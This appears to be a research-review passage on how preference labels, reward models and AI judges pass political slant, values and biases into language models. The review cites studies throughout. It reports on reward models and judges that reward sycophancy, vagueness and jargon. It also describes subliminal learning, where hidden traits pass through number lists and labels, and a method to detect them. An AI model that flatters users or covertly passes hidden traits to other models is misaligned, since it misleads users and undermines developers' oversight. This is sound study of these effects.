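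A classifier of this kind can't detect tone or register across a whole sentence, and the test pairs may differ in both. Fulay and colleagues had a small Gemma model classify the statements. On average, it gave the left-leaning ones a 0.81 probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 0.65 probability of being conservative. GPT-3.5 may therefore have written more typical statements for one side than for the other.

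The left-leaning statements in the test may also be true more often. The controls do not address this, because nobody rated the factual claims in the pairs. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that such an association is real. He holds that training for harmlessness rewards inclusion and fairness, while developers' guidelines omit values such as loyalty, authority and sanctity that matter more to conservatives. He adds that training for honesty rewards agreement with expert consensus, which people on the far right reject more often on climate and vaccines.

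The harmlessness half of this argument can't explain a slant in models trained only on facts. The honesty half could explain the result for climate change, but it fits other topics poorly. The gap in favour of the left was widest on labour unions, where most of the dispute is about values and interests. On the death penalty, models trained on facts favoured the right. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues' finding as evidence, so his argument is an interpretation of their result rather than independent support for it.

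Communications of the ACM reports another possibility, that a model may already associate truth with certain political leanings before fine-tuning, and that training on fairly neutral facts strengthens the association. This would fit the finding that the slant grows with model size, since larger models absorb more of the associations in their pretraining text. It would also mean that a developer could train on perfectly neutral facts and still get a slanted reward model. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open, and their controls rule out only overt political content and, for three of the datasets, simple wording as causes.

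### Whether the slant is shared

For the second condition, whether reward models lean the same way matters more than why they lean. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models, including UltraRM, with American survey respondents. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 opinion questions. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and measured how far these were from the answers of 60 social groups.

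The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme political views less well. This doesn't look much like a left-wing profile, even though UltraRM had leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' test. The method may explain part of the difference, because a reward model that scores all the answers about equally yields nearly equal probabilities, which resemble the opinions of any group whose views are evenly spread. But the models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67 overall and 0.83 among political parties, so they do share a pattern of preferences.

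Prompted judges also agree with each other. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from different parts of the political range it had measured, and agreement between them had a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, the judges gave a clearly left-wing control answer an average of 50.1, a clearly right-wing one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5. The scores for the balanced answer had a standard deviation of only 1.59. If that answer really was balanced, the judges were all wrong by nearly the same amount, and averaging their scores would not remove the error. But it was a single answer, and no outside standard confirmed that it was neutral.

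A political lean on abstract statements may not carry over to concrete decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and found that they agreed with the left, as in earlier studies. He then put 48 real Swiss referenda to nine leading models, whose votes were centrist and inconsistent across languages. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Fulay and colleagues' test pairs resemble the questionnaire more than the referenda, so they may overstate how far a reward model would shift a language model's position on a specific proposal. Questionnaires don't fully account for the slant, though. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most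 popular models.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model usually begins as a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that some of that model's values remain after the preference training meant to replace them. They asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which avoids the randomness of sampling.

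The researchers used 54 versions of the question, expanded from three in an earlier study. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. They then looked up the scores the models gave to words that psychologists had classified as expressing agency, such as "success" and "skills", or communion, such as "love" and "friends". Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In earlier work, one developer had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data. The Llama model's top answers were still variations of "Freedom", while the Gemma model's were still variations of "Love".

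To find the source, Christian and colleagues turned to the underlying language models. The formula for the optimal policy can be rearranged to give the reward that would turn one model, π₁, into another, π₂:

r(y) = β log( π₂(y) / π₁(y) ) + constant

This ratio can be enormous for nonsense tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, p from the first model and q from the second:

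½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.02 and Llama gives it 0.40. The score is the average probability times the log of the ratio, 0.21 × ln 20, or about 0.63. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger ratio, but its score is practically zero. On the real models, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. Even before any instruction training, the pretrained versions differed in how they ranked agency and communion words.

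Christian and colleagues also measured how much preference data it takes to remove the difference. They trained small Llama and Gemma reward models with identical settings on sets of 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama or Gemma. Two publicly released reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve features of the base model, which may have kept the gap open.

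The choice of base model therefore affects the reward. A developer could buy every label from human raters and still get part of its reward from Meta's or Google's pretraining. If the policy starts from the same base model, the base model's values affect the optimum twice, through π_ref and through r. The owner of a popular base model may influence other developers' models without labelling anything. But identical labels produced different rewards on different base models, which counts against the idea that one labeller makes all models alike.

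These experiments concern values and one-word answers such as "freedom" and "love", which are not claims that could be false. They make it more plausible that the political slant also comes from pretraining, but Christian and colleagues did not trace the origin of that slant.

### How reward models exaggerate their labels

Reward models can also turn a weak pattern in their labels into a strong preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. They gave the pairs to four reward models and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and collected three human verdicts on each pair.

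On average, a model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. The features' average correlation was weakly negative with human preferences (−0.12) and positive with a reward model's preferences (0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices than of people's, but this understates the problem because the correlations have opposite signs.

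They traced some of this to the training data shared by all four reward models. When only one of two answers used jargon, the labels favoured it only 54.4 per cent of the time, yet the trained reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Lists were less of a problem because, although the labels favoured them 65.5 per cent of the time, the raters in the test liked them too. A slight bias in the labels can therefore grow twice, first when a reward model learns from the labels and again when the policy learns from the reward model.

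The preference for vagueness is the most clearly relevant to truth. In one example, the specific answer links exercise to less visceral fat and a lower risk of diabetes, while the vague one lists broad benefits for weight and well-being. The specific answer is easier to check. A language model rewarded for vague answers would make fewer false statements partly because it would make fewer definite claims.

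Adding training pairs with the vague or jargon-filled answer labelled as worse reduced the reward models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, because the models had already favoured flattering answers less often than people did.

The prompted judges chose the answer that agreed excessively with the user about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. A policy trained on such choices would tend to assert whatever its user already believed. This would distort what models claim, but it would give users, rather than the judge's owner, influence over those claims.

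### One constitution, three rewards

Constitutional AI is supposed to make such preferences a matter of written policy. In its published constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to be sycophantic, meaning not to change its verdict to please the user. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tested what other models reward when they apply this text. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 break the constitution into 329 separately scored behaviours and used 89 of them. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B then each ranked a set of answers under the constitution and scored the same answers on the 89 behaviours.

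A linear model estimated how much each behaviour contributed to the rankings. To detect sycophancy, the grader compared an answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS, as the constitution requires, but near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. Gemma's rankings therefore rewarded a behaviour that it had been prompted to discourage. This result is tentative because each weight depends on the other 88, and sycophancy may overlap with qualities such as warmth that the rubric captures imperfectly.

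The same written principles thus produced three different rewards. Anthropic wrote the principles, but the rewards also depended on how each judge interpreted them, which limited Anthropic's control. A short list of principles is easier to inspect than thousands of private labels, as Bai and colleagues argue, but a developer has to examine a judge's choices, not just the principles, to find out what it will reward.

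Whoever sets the weights has much firmer control. When Gaebler and colleagues penalised sycophancy directly, all three trained models became much less sensitive to whether a user claimed to like or dislike a text. They also raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, selected the highest-scoring answers, and trained each model to imitate them. All three models moved towards conservative positions, even on topics left out of training. Across the settings tried, the models covered a political range comparable to that of existing models, while their general knowledge stayed broadly stable. A developer could therefore shift a model's politics by changing two weights, without editing the constitution. In this experiment the developer was steering its own model, which is far easier than steering someone else's.

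### What human raters do differently

Models trained with human feedback showed political slant before AI-generated labels became common. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes a study in which newer models expressed more than 99 per cent approval of President Biden, while opinion polls were far more mixed. It notes that models can pick up the views of annotators, and of the companies that hire them, through feedback.

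People's labels also differ by party. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), raters of different political affiliations labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news, and models trained on each group's labels reflected that group's leanings. Language models given no examples agreed about equally with Democrats and Independents, and less with Republicans. Replacing a politically mixed group of raters with such a model would move the labels on this subject away from Republicans' judgments.

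Human error can also be biased, although Lambert's rule of thumb suggests it is harmless noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from human feedback data, which reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so it was partly bias rather than noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that shared working conditions may make raters err together.

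*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) offers weak evidence about how far a judge's politics spread to the models trained on its preferences. It ranks 20 conversational models by political slant, combining four measures that include similarity to the language of each party in Congress and sentiment towards politicians. All the models leaned left, and further than base models without conversational training. Zephyr 7B, whose preference data followed the UltraFeedback method, was the fifth least slanted, while GPT-4 Turbo was fifteenth and GPT-4o seventeenth. Another model built on Zephyr's base, Mistral 7B, was third. This is a single case and proves little, but Zephyr ranked much closer to the other Mistral-based model than to the GPT-4 models.

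Machine labels therefore did not introduce political slant, but they make it harder to balance. A developer can recruit raters from an under-represented party and compare their labels with everyone else's. The closely matched scores in *PoliticsBench* suggest that adding another company's judge may not add as much disagreement. Prompting is not a dependable substitute for recruiting raters either, since Elle found no evidence that describing a target group in the prompt could steer reward models away from their existing biases.

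## Training experiments on what passes from labeller to model

Controlled experiments isolate the effect of preference labels by training copies of one model on different labels, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the copies' answers. Comparing released models such as Zephyr and GPT-4 can't isolate this effect, because they also differ in size, pretraining text and example answers. In controlled experiments, labels have changed the opinions in models' answers and the models' scores on questions about popular misconceptions, but have barely changed the amount of factual knowledge the models have.

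### Feedback from simulated Democrats and Republicans

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test with political content in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained one copy of a model on mostly Democratic feedback and another on mostly Republican feedback. The questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, and the training set was the 500 on which supporters of the two parties differed most. The model wrote eight answers to each, and every answer had to pick one of the survey's options.

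Törnberg and colleagues simulated the users who rated these answers, with 50 per question, nine tenths from one party and one tenth from the other. A simulated Democrat always preferred the answer whose option had the most support among Democrats in the survey and rejected the one with the least. Simulated Republicans followed the same rule with Republican figures. This makes each party look more united than it is, because on a two-option question every simulated member picks the majority option, whether 55 or 95 per cent of the party supported it. The researchers describe the design as a deliberately strong test of the mechanism, not an estimate of what happens in the market.

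The copies were trained with DPO and tested on 160 new questions that also divided the parties. The figures for full training are averages over five runs.

| Model | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers | The same after lighter training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tried |

In every run, the copy trained on Democratic feedback chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. The lighter training, which made one pass through the data instead of two and used a third of the learning rate, left the copies nearly identical. The same labels can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on how heavily the developer trains on them.

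The political shift was much smaller than the number of changed answers suggests. Törnberg and colleagues score each answer by subtracting its support among Republicans from its support among Democrats, then compare the two copies' average scores. The rates they report for a later simulation imply a gap of only about 2 to 5 percentage points after full training. The two Qwen copies disagreed on about 65 of 160 questions. If every question had two options, one backed by 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans and the other by the reverse, each switch would change that question's score by 40 points, and a net 18 switches would produce an average gap of 4.5 points. Many of the disagreements must therefore have cancelled out politically or had little partisan meaning. Some were probably random, but the researchers did not train pairs on the same labels to check.

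A labeller's slant on one subject sometimes spread to subjects that the labels did not cover, but not predictably. When the researchers removed a subject, such as economic policy, from training and tested only on that subject, the Qwen copies still disagreed on 34 to 40 per cent of questions, depending on the prompt format, and kept about two thirds or more of their political gap. Mistral's political slant carried over reliably only to economic and welfare questions, and GPT-OSS's results varied by subject and prompt.

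In a smaller experiment with copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, Törnberg and colleagues replaced a growing share of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback drawn from the whole survey population. Disagreement between the copies fell from 31.9 per cent with separate feedback to 16.9 per cent when half was shared and 3.8 per cent when all of it was. They ran each condition only once, but the decline was steady. Developers who all used the same AI labeller would be sharing feedback in much the same way.

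Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers. If companies train on their own users' feedback, this sorting could make the models diverge politically. In a simulation of 5,000 users and four models, small initial differences grew when each model learned from its own users and mostly disappeared when all four learned from everyone. A common labeller could therefore prevent a partisan split between models, but only by training them all toward one target, which somebody would have to choose.

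Labels can also teach a model to vary its opinions by audience. In one exploratory run per model, the researchers gave balanced feedback on prompts that all stated the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19 to 24 per cent of new questions, while Qwen did so for 3 to 4 per cent. A test that never mentions the user's politics would not detect this effect.

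### What labels do to scores on factual tests

Survey questions measure opinions, so they can't show whether labels change a model's factual claims. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained one 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, separately on each of 14 public preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. Two of these concern facts: TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and MMLU, which uses exam questions.

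Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train a model on different preference datasets. Before this training, the model scored 56.6 on TruthfulQA and 55.4 on MMLU. Afterwards, its TruthfulQA score ranged from 54.7 to 69.3 depending on the dataset, but its MMLU score stayed between 54.7 and 55.7. They conclude that public preference data improves truthfulness and style but does little to teach a model new facts. One would expect this, because preference labels only record a choice between existing answers.

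For a fairer comparison of labellers, they also cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each. The table shows TruthfulQA scores.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | DPO, full dataset | DPO, 60,908 pairs | PPO, 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Website users' votes | 67.4 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human raters | 65.6 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | Language model | 68.2 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
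| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

With equal numbers of pairs, the two machine-labelled datasets raised the score by about 12 points under DPO, while human labels raised it by 3 and website votes did not raise it. With several times as many pairs, the votes and human labels produced nearly as large a gain as the machine labels. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the labeller may not explain the whole difference. The effect of the labels varied with the training method, and the Nectar model scored 8 points lower with PPO than with DPO.

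Two other datasets allow a somewhat closer comparison because both came from the AlpacaFarm project. Training on its human preferences gave a TruthfulQA score of 56.1, and training on its GPT-4 preferences gave 57.7. Both gave an MMLU score of 55.3. The GPT-4 set was twice as large, which could be enough to explain the 1.6-point difference on TruthfulQA.

The form of the labels mattered too. Ivison and colleagues tested parts of UltraFeedback and suggested that scoring qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately matters more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. The benefit doesn't seem to require GPT-4 doing the scoring. People scored HelpSteer's answers in the same way, and its 9,270 pairs did about as well across all the benchmarks as HH-RLHF's 158,530.

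Averaging GPT-4's separate scores produced a TruthfulQA result 1.7 points higher than using its single overall score. When the Tülu 3 team tried five judges from two companies, the results differed by only 0.7 points. The two experiments used different models and tests from different times, but they suggest that how a developer chooses to use a judge can matter as much as whose judge it is.

### Matching Tülu 3 without a judge

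In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether Tülu 3 needed GPT-4o's judgements by training a model without them. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter starting model, but had two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, answer each prompt. The 3B model's answer was always labelled the winner, as the larger model's was in the unjudged pairs for OLMo 3 and SmolLM3. They then had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs, so that only the labels changed.

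| Preference data | TruthfulQA | PopQA | MMLU | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8 | 29.6 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | 56.1 | 30.3 | 69.8 | 63.0 |
| Qwen pairs, larger model always wins | 57.7 | 31.7 | 69.4 | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.4 | 31.5 | 69.9 | 62.9 |

The model trained without any judge matched the original, which had needed stronger models to write the answers and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labels. Much of what preference training contributes therefore doesn't depend on a frontier model's judgments. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) makes a similar case for labels from small models, arguing that on some tasks a top model's extra ability may add little to the quality of its feedback.

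The last two rows are the most informative for the third condition. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5 per cent of pairs, so it reversed about a fifth of the labels. These reversals raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.7 points, while scores on PopQA and MMLU, which test recall, moved by half a point or less. The choice of labeller changed how the model answered questions about common misconceptions but changed little of what it could recall. The higher score may partly reflect a more cautious style, which a model could learn without changing what it treats as true. Because this is a single comparison, chance may also explain some of the gain.

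GPT-4o was better informed than the smaller model, and its labels made that model more truthful by this measure. But the same training would presumably also teach the model a misconception if the labels favoured it.

None of these experiments used judges that disagreed about a disputed fact. A direct test would have two such judges label the same answers on that subject, train a separate copy of one model on each set of labels, and compare what the copies asserted. Geng and colleagues' relabelling experiment comes closest, but its test questions had accepted answers.

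### Labels pass on a direction

Small models can improve a larger one because preference training uses the difference between two answers, which Geng and colleagues call the delta. They demonstrated this with a small Llama model that averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three sections over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The average fell to 1.1 when they reversed the labels, and was 6.1 when both answers had three sections.

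The model had learned to use more headings, and the labels set no limit on how many. A judge that slightly prefers confident claims, or claims favourable to one side, could similarly make a model far more confident or one-sided than any of the training answers. However, it is much easier to make a model add headings than to change what it treats as true, and developers would notice an answer made entirely of headings before releasing the model.

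Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on how closely it points towards the truth. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a model and the truth, with α₀ for the student, α_c for the teacher whose answers win, and α_r for the weaker teacher. Training helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · overlap > 0

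The first term is the useful signal from the difference between the teachers. The overlap measures how much more the stronger teacher's errors align with the student's errors than the weaker teacher's do. In a space with very many dimensions, unrelated errors barely overlap, so the condition nearly always holds and even two poor teachers can improve a good student.

Real models' errors are related, however. For a student with α₀ = 0.8 and teachers with α_c = 0.7 and α_r = 0.6, the useful signal is 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.036. If the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, a correlation of just over 0.1 between the stronger teacher's errors and the student's violates the condition. If both teachers share the student's errors to the same degree, the overlap is close to zero or negative, and the guarantee still holds. This may be one reason why pairing two models from the same family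 works well. The numbers are invented, but they show how a judge could strengthen a mistake by rewarding answers that contain it over answers that don't.

### Example answers compared with verdicts

Developers also take more than labels from strong models. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether GPT-4 is more useful for writing answers or for judging them. Many developers at the time first trained their models to imitate answers from the weaker GPT-3.5, then used GPT-4 for preference labels. The labels seemed to help a great deal, but only the labelling stage used the stronger model.

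The researchers compared training methods on the same prompts. For most models, training on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preference labels raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over training on those answers alone. But training on GPT-4's answers, without any labels, did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's labels afterwards improved the win rate little or not at all. Results were similar when Claude supplied both the answers and the labels. The scoring should have favoured training on labels, because the model that supplied them also judged the final test.

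Sharma and colleagues suggest that a student model's own answers limit how much it can learn from preference labels. If a strong model's typical answer is better than nearly everything the student writes, the student gains more from copying the strong model than from learning which of its own answers are better. In their example with 100 possible actions, the teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Training the student on preference labels for its own choices leaves it well below the teacher's level, even if every label is correct, so imitating the teacher works better.

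Sharma and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the delta learning experiments by Geng and colleagues, in which preference training on a 3-billion-parameter model's answers worked better than imitating a 72-billion-parameter model's answers. But the model in those experiments had already learned from strong example answers, so it had less to gain from more of them. The two studies also used different tests, and Sharma and colleagues measured only how well a model follows instructions, as judged by GPT-4 or Claude.

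Both studies weaken the case that a particular company's verdicts are indispensable. They also suggest that a company influences a model more through example answers than through verdicts, which fits the finding that students picked up far more of a judge's preferences from imitating its answers than from its DPO labels. Replacing OpenAI's judge would do little to reduce OpenAI's influence on a model that had already imitated GPT-4. However, the evidence from Sharma and colleagues is old and covers DPO on a fixed set of pairs. In GRPO, the student keeps writing new answers as it improves, so a judge has many more chances to influence it.

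### Hidden traits in lists of numbers

A label can also carry a trait that has no visible connection with the text, through an effect called subliminal learning. In the original demonstration, a model with a favourite animal wrote lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists came to prefer the same animal.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge could do this without writing anything. Their student, Qwen 2.5 7B, had no special preference and wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy of Qwen judged them. The researchers measured how probable the judge found each continuation with an instruction to love cats, for example, and how probable it found the same continuation with a neutral instruction. The score was the difference:

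Δs = log P(numbers | loves cats) − log P(numbers | neutral)

The continuation with the highest score became the winner and the one with the lowest the loser. The researchers trained the student with DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs, then asked it to choose its favourite from five animals. They also trained one version with every label reversed and a control version on labels from a neutral judge. The table gives the change in the student's preference for the animal, in points.

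| Judge's favourite | Normal labels, compared with control | Reversed labels, compared with control | Gap between normal and reversed | Gap after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Labels on plain numbers had a clear effect on the student for two animals, but hardly any for the third. Magistrali and colleagues say the effect can grow with repeated training. It grew when the student imitated the winning lists, though from a much lower starting level. With DPO, it shrank for all three animals.

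The paper also describes the channel as one bit per comparison. This understates it somewhat, because picking a winner and a loser from five candidates allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits. The scoring method matters more, because subtracting the neutral score isolates the judge's bias, and nobody training a useful model would do that by accident.

Under more ordinary conditions the effect mostly broke down. In a preliminary test, the judge read two lists and named the one that better reflected its preferences. If the trait had passed to the student, the student trained on normal labels should have liked the animal more than the one trained on reversed labels on well over half the questions. It did so on 0 per cent of questions for cats, 12 per cent for lions and 34 per cent for pandas. When the researchers both trained and instructed the judge to love the animal, the figures were 2, 84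 and 62 per cent. A judge that answers in words may therefore pass on a hidden trait in some cases, but it doesn't reliably shift the student towards its own preference.

### Hidden traits in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same question using GRPO, without the subtraction. The students were Llama and Qwen models with one to two billion parameters. Each student's judge was its own original model, which the researchers had either instructed or trained to favour a particular animal. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward for each list was the probability the judge assigned to it.

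Training on such rewards also changes a student in many ways unrelated to animals. To cancel out these changes, Kim and Choi trained each student twice from the same starting point, for example once under a judge that favoured sloths and once under a judge that favoured lemurs. They then compared how far each run had shifted the student towards one animal over the other. They used two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, for a total of 48 combinations.

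Two combinations failed an initial check because the student wrote too few valid lists. Transfer appeared in 17 of the other 46 at a 5 per cent false-discovery rate, so about one in twenty of these positive findings would be expected to be false. All 17 shifts went in the judge's direction. When the researchers removed the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared in both combinations they tried, while the student changed as much as before in other respects.

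The effects were tiny. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animal names by a factor of about 1.07 between the two runs. A student that started evenly balanced would then give the first animal a probability of 50.9 per cent under one judge and 49.1 per cent under the other. The animals that students named in sampled answers changed in only two of twelve combinations, and neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

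Kim and Choi explain why the trait sometimes fails to pass. For the first training step, the change in preference is roughly

ΔS ≈ η Σ d(c) · k(c)

where the sum runs over the lists c that the student wrote and η is the learning rate. The factor d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for a list. The factor k(c) measures how far the student's animal preference moves when that list becomes more probable. A list with d = 0.1 contributes +0.2 if k is 2, but −0.2 if k is −2. The judge's favourite lists must therefore happen to be ones that push this particular student the right way. For invented words, the link was mostly letters shared with the animal's name, and for numbers it was mostly their size.

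This explanation also suggests that the judge's attitude to an animal matters less than the mention of the animal's name. A judge told to hate an animal preferred largely the same numbers as one told to love it. In six combinations chosen for a further test, transfer occurred in five when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate it and in two when the animal was mentioned neutrally. The student therefore partly learned an association with a word rather than an opinion.

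The results most relevant to control across companies come from tests in which the judge and student were different models. Transfer was not established in any of the 46 combinations that paired Llama students with Qwen judges or Qwen students with Llama judges. Nor was it established in 16 trials with judges of 8 billion parameters, some from the student's own family. The new judges' preferences among lists were just as clear, but their correlation with those of the student's own model was at most 0.12. Small effects between families could have escaped detection, but transfer pooled across all combinations was clearly weaker than transfer within one model.

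Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Transfer appeared at some stage in seven of twelve combinations. It remained in six at the end of training, but in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's preference. Rudeness and harshness appeared in some Qwen students' descriptions of themselves, but the implied choices moved by no more than one percentage point.

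The paper presents this method as standard GRPO with a language model as judge, but most such judges write a verdict or fill in a rubric. Here the reward is based on the probability the judge assigns to a text, which is closer to the on-policy distillation used at DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

### When traits cross between models

Other evidence shows that a shared starting point helps hidden traits pass between models but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models to imitate number lists generated by a model with a preference for one animal. They varied the relationship between the two models and counted how often a student's preference for that animal was stronger than every control student's.

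When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97 per cent of runs, and in those runs the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia and the other an OLMo, which has a different architecture, it happened in 14 per cent of runs, still far more often than expected by chance, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. But these students copied whole lists, and a preference label gives a student much less to copy.

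Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through natural text, even after filtering. One of these used a method that needs no biased labels. It keeps only the pairs in an existing preference dataset that agree best with a hidden instruction, such as to like a certain animal. Each remaining pair looks normal, but the selection as a whole can give a model the trait.

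This gives considerable power to whoever assembles a dataset. A judge's owner has less power, because the developer normally decides which prompts to send and which labels to keep. The owner would have to build a bias into the judge's choices and hope it survived the developer's filtering.

A developer can also look for this kind of bias. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for an instruction that makes a model most likely to produce a training dataset before the model is trained on it. On number lists generated by a model with a favourite animal, their method recovered an instruction naming the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also reliably detected the hidden instruction behind selected sets of real preference pairs. So a bias that no reader would notice in a single example can be detectable in the whole dataset.

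### From favourite animals to beliefs

A model's favourite animal is easy to change through training because little else the model has learned favours one answer, but a factual belief usually has support from many pretraining texts. Suppose a model gives Ramaphosa a probability of 95 per cent and Zuma 5 per cent as South Africa's president, and a hidden signal then shifts the odds towards Zuma by the factor of 1.07 that Kim and Choi found. Ramaphosa's probability would fall to 94.7 per cent. On a disputed question where the model was evenly divided, the same change in odds would raise one answer's probability from 50 to 51.7 per cent. Longer training could increase the effect, but a developer would usually combine the judge's reward with other signals, which Kim and Choi's student models did not have.

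The risk could rise or fall with model size. Magistrali and colleagues note that earlier work found weaker subliminal effects in small open models than in larger commercial ones, so experiments on small students may understate the risk. But larger models have also learned more, so a trait with little support would have to outweigh more evidence. Experiments on animal preferences or harshness can't settle this, because neither trait has a correct answer that a model could have learned.

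Visible content is a more plausible way for labels to change a model's beliefs. GPT-4o's labels changed an 8-billion-parameter model's score on questions about misconceptions by several points, and simulated partisans shifted the opinions of a 20-billion-parameter model. Both effects involved content that a judge could recognise and reward in ordinary training. Both models were fairly small, however. A frontier model might be harder to shift on facts it has learned thoroughly, but no harder on questions where its training text is divided.

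The hidden transfer of traits, which doesn't show in the text, works best when judge and student are the same model, as they are at DeepSeek. There it would mainly reinforce traits that the developer's model already has. A few companies could gain control if they rented their judges to many others, but they would have to rely mostly on preferences that appear in the text, where customers can look for them.

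## Whether released models are growing alike, and whether feedback is the cause

The fourth condition is that models from different developers grow alike because of machine labels. Training experiments can show that labels can shift a model, but not whether the models people use are converging. Researchers have therefore compared the answers of released models, but they disagree about the trend, mostly because they measure different features of the answers. Evidence about the cause comes from the few developers that publish a model at each stage of its training.

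### Repetition and resemblance

A model's answers can become more repetitive without becoming more like other models' answers. Suppose models A and B both compare time to a river in half their answers and to a thief in the other half. The table shows the chance that two randomly chosen answers make the same comparison, before training and after each of two possible training outcomes.

| | Both answers from one model | One answer from each model |
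|---|---|---|
| Before training: both models half river, half thief | 50% | 50% |
| After training: both models always river | 100% | 100% |
| After training: A always river, B always thief | 100% | 0% |

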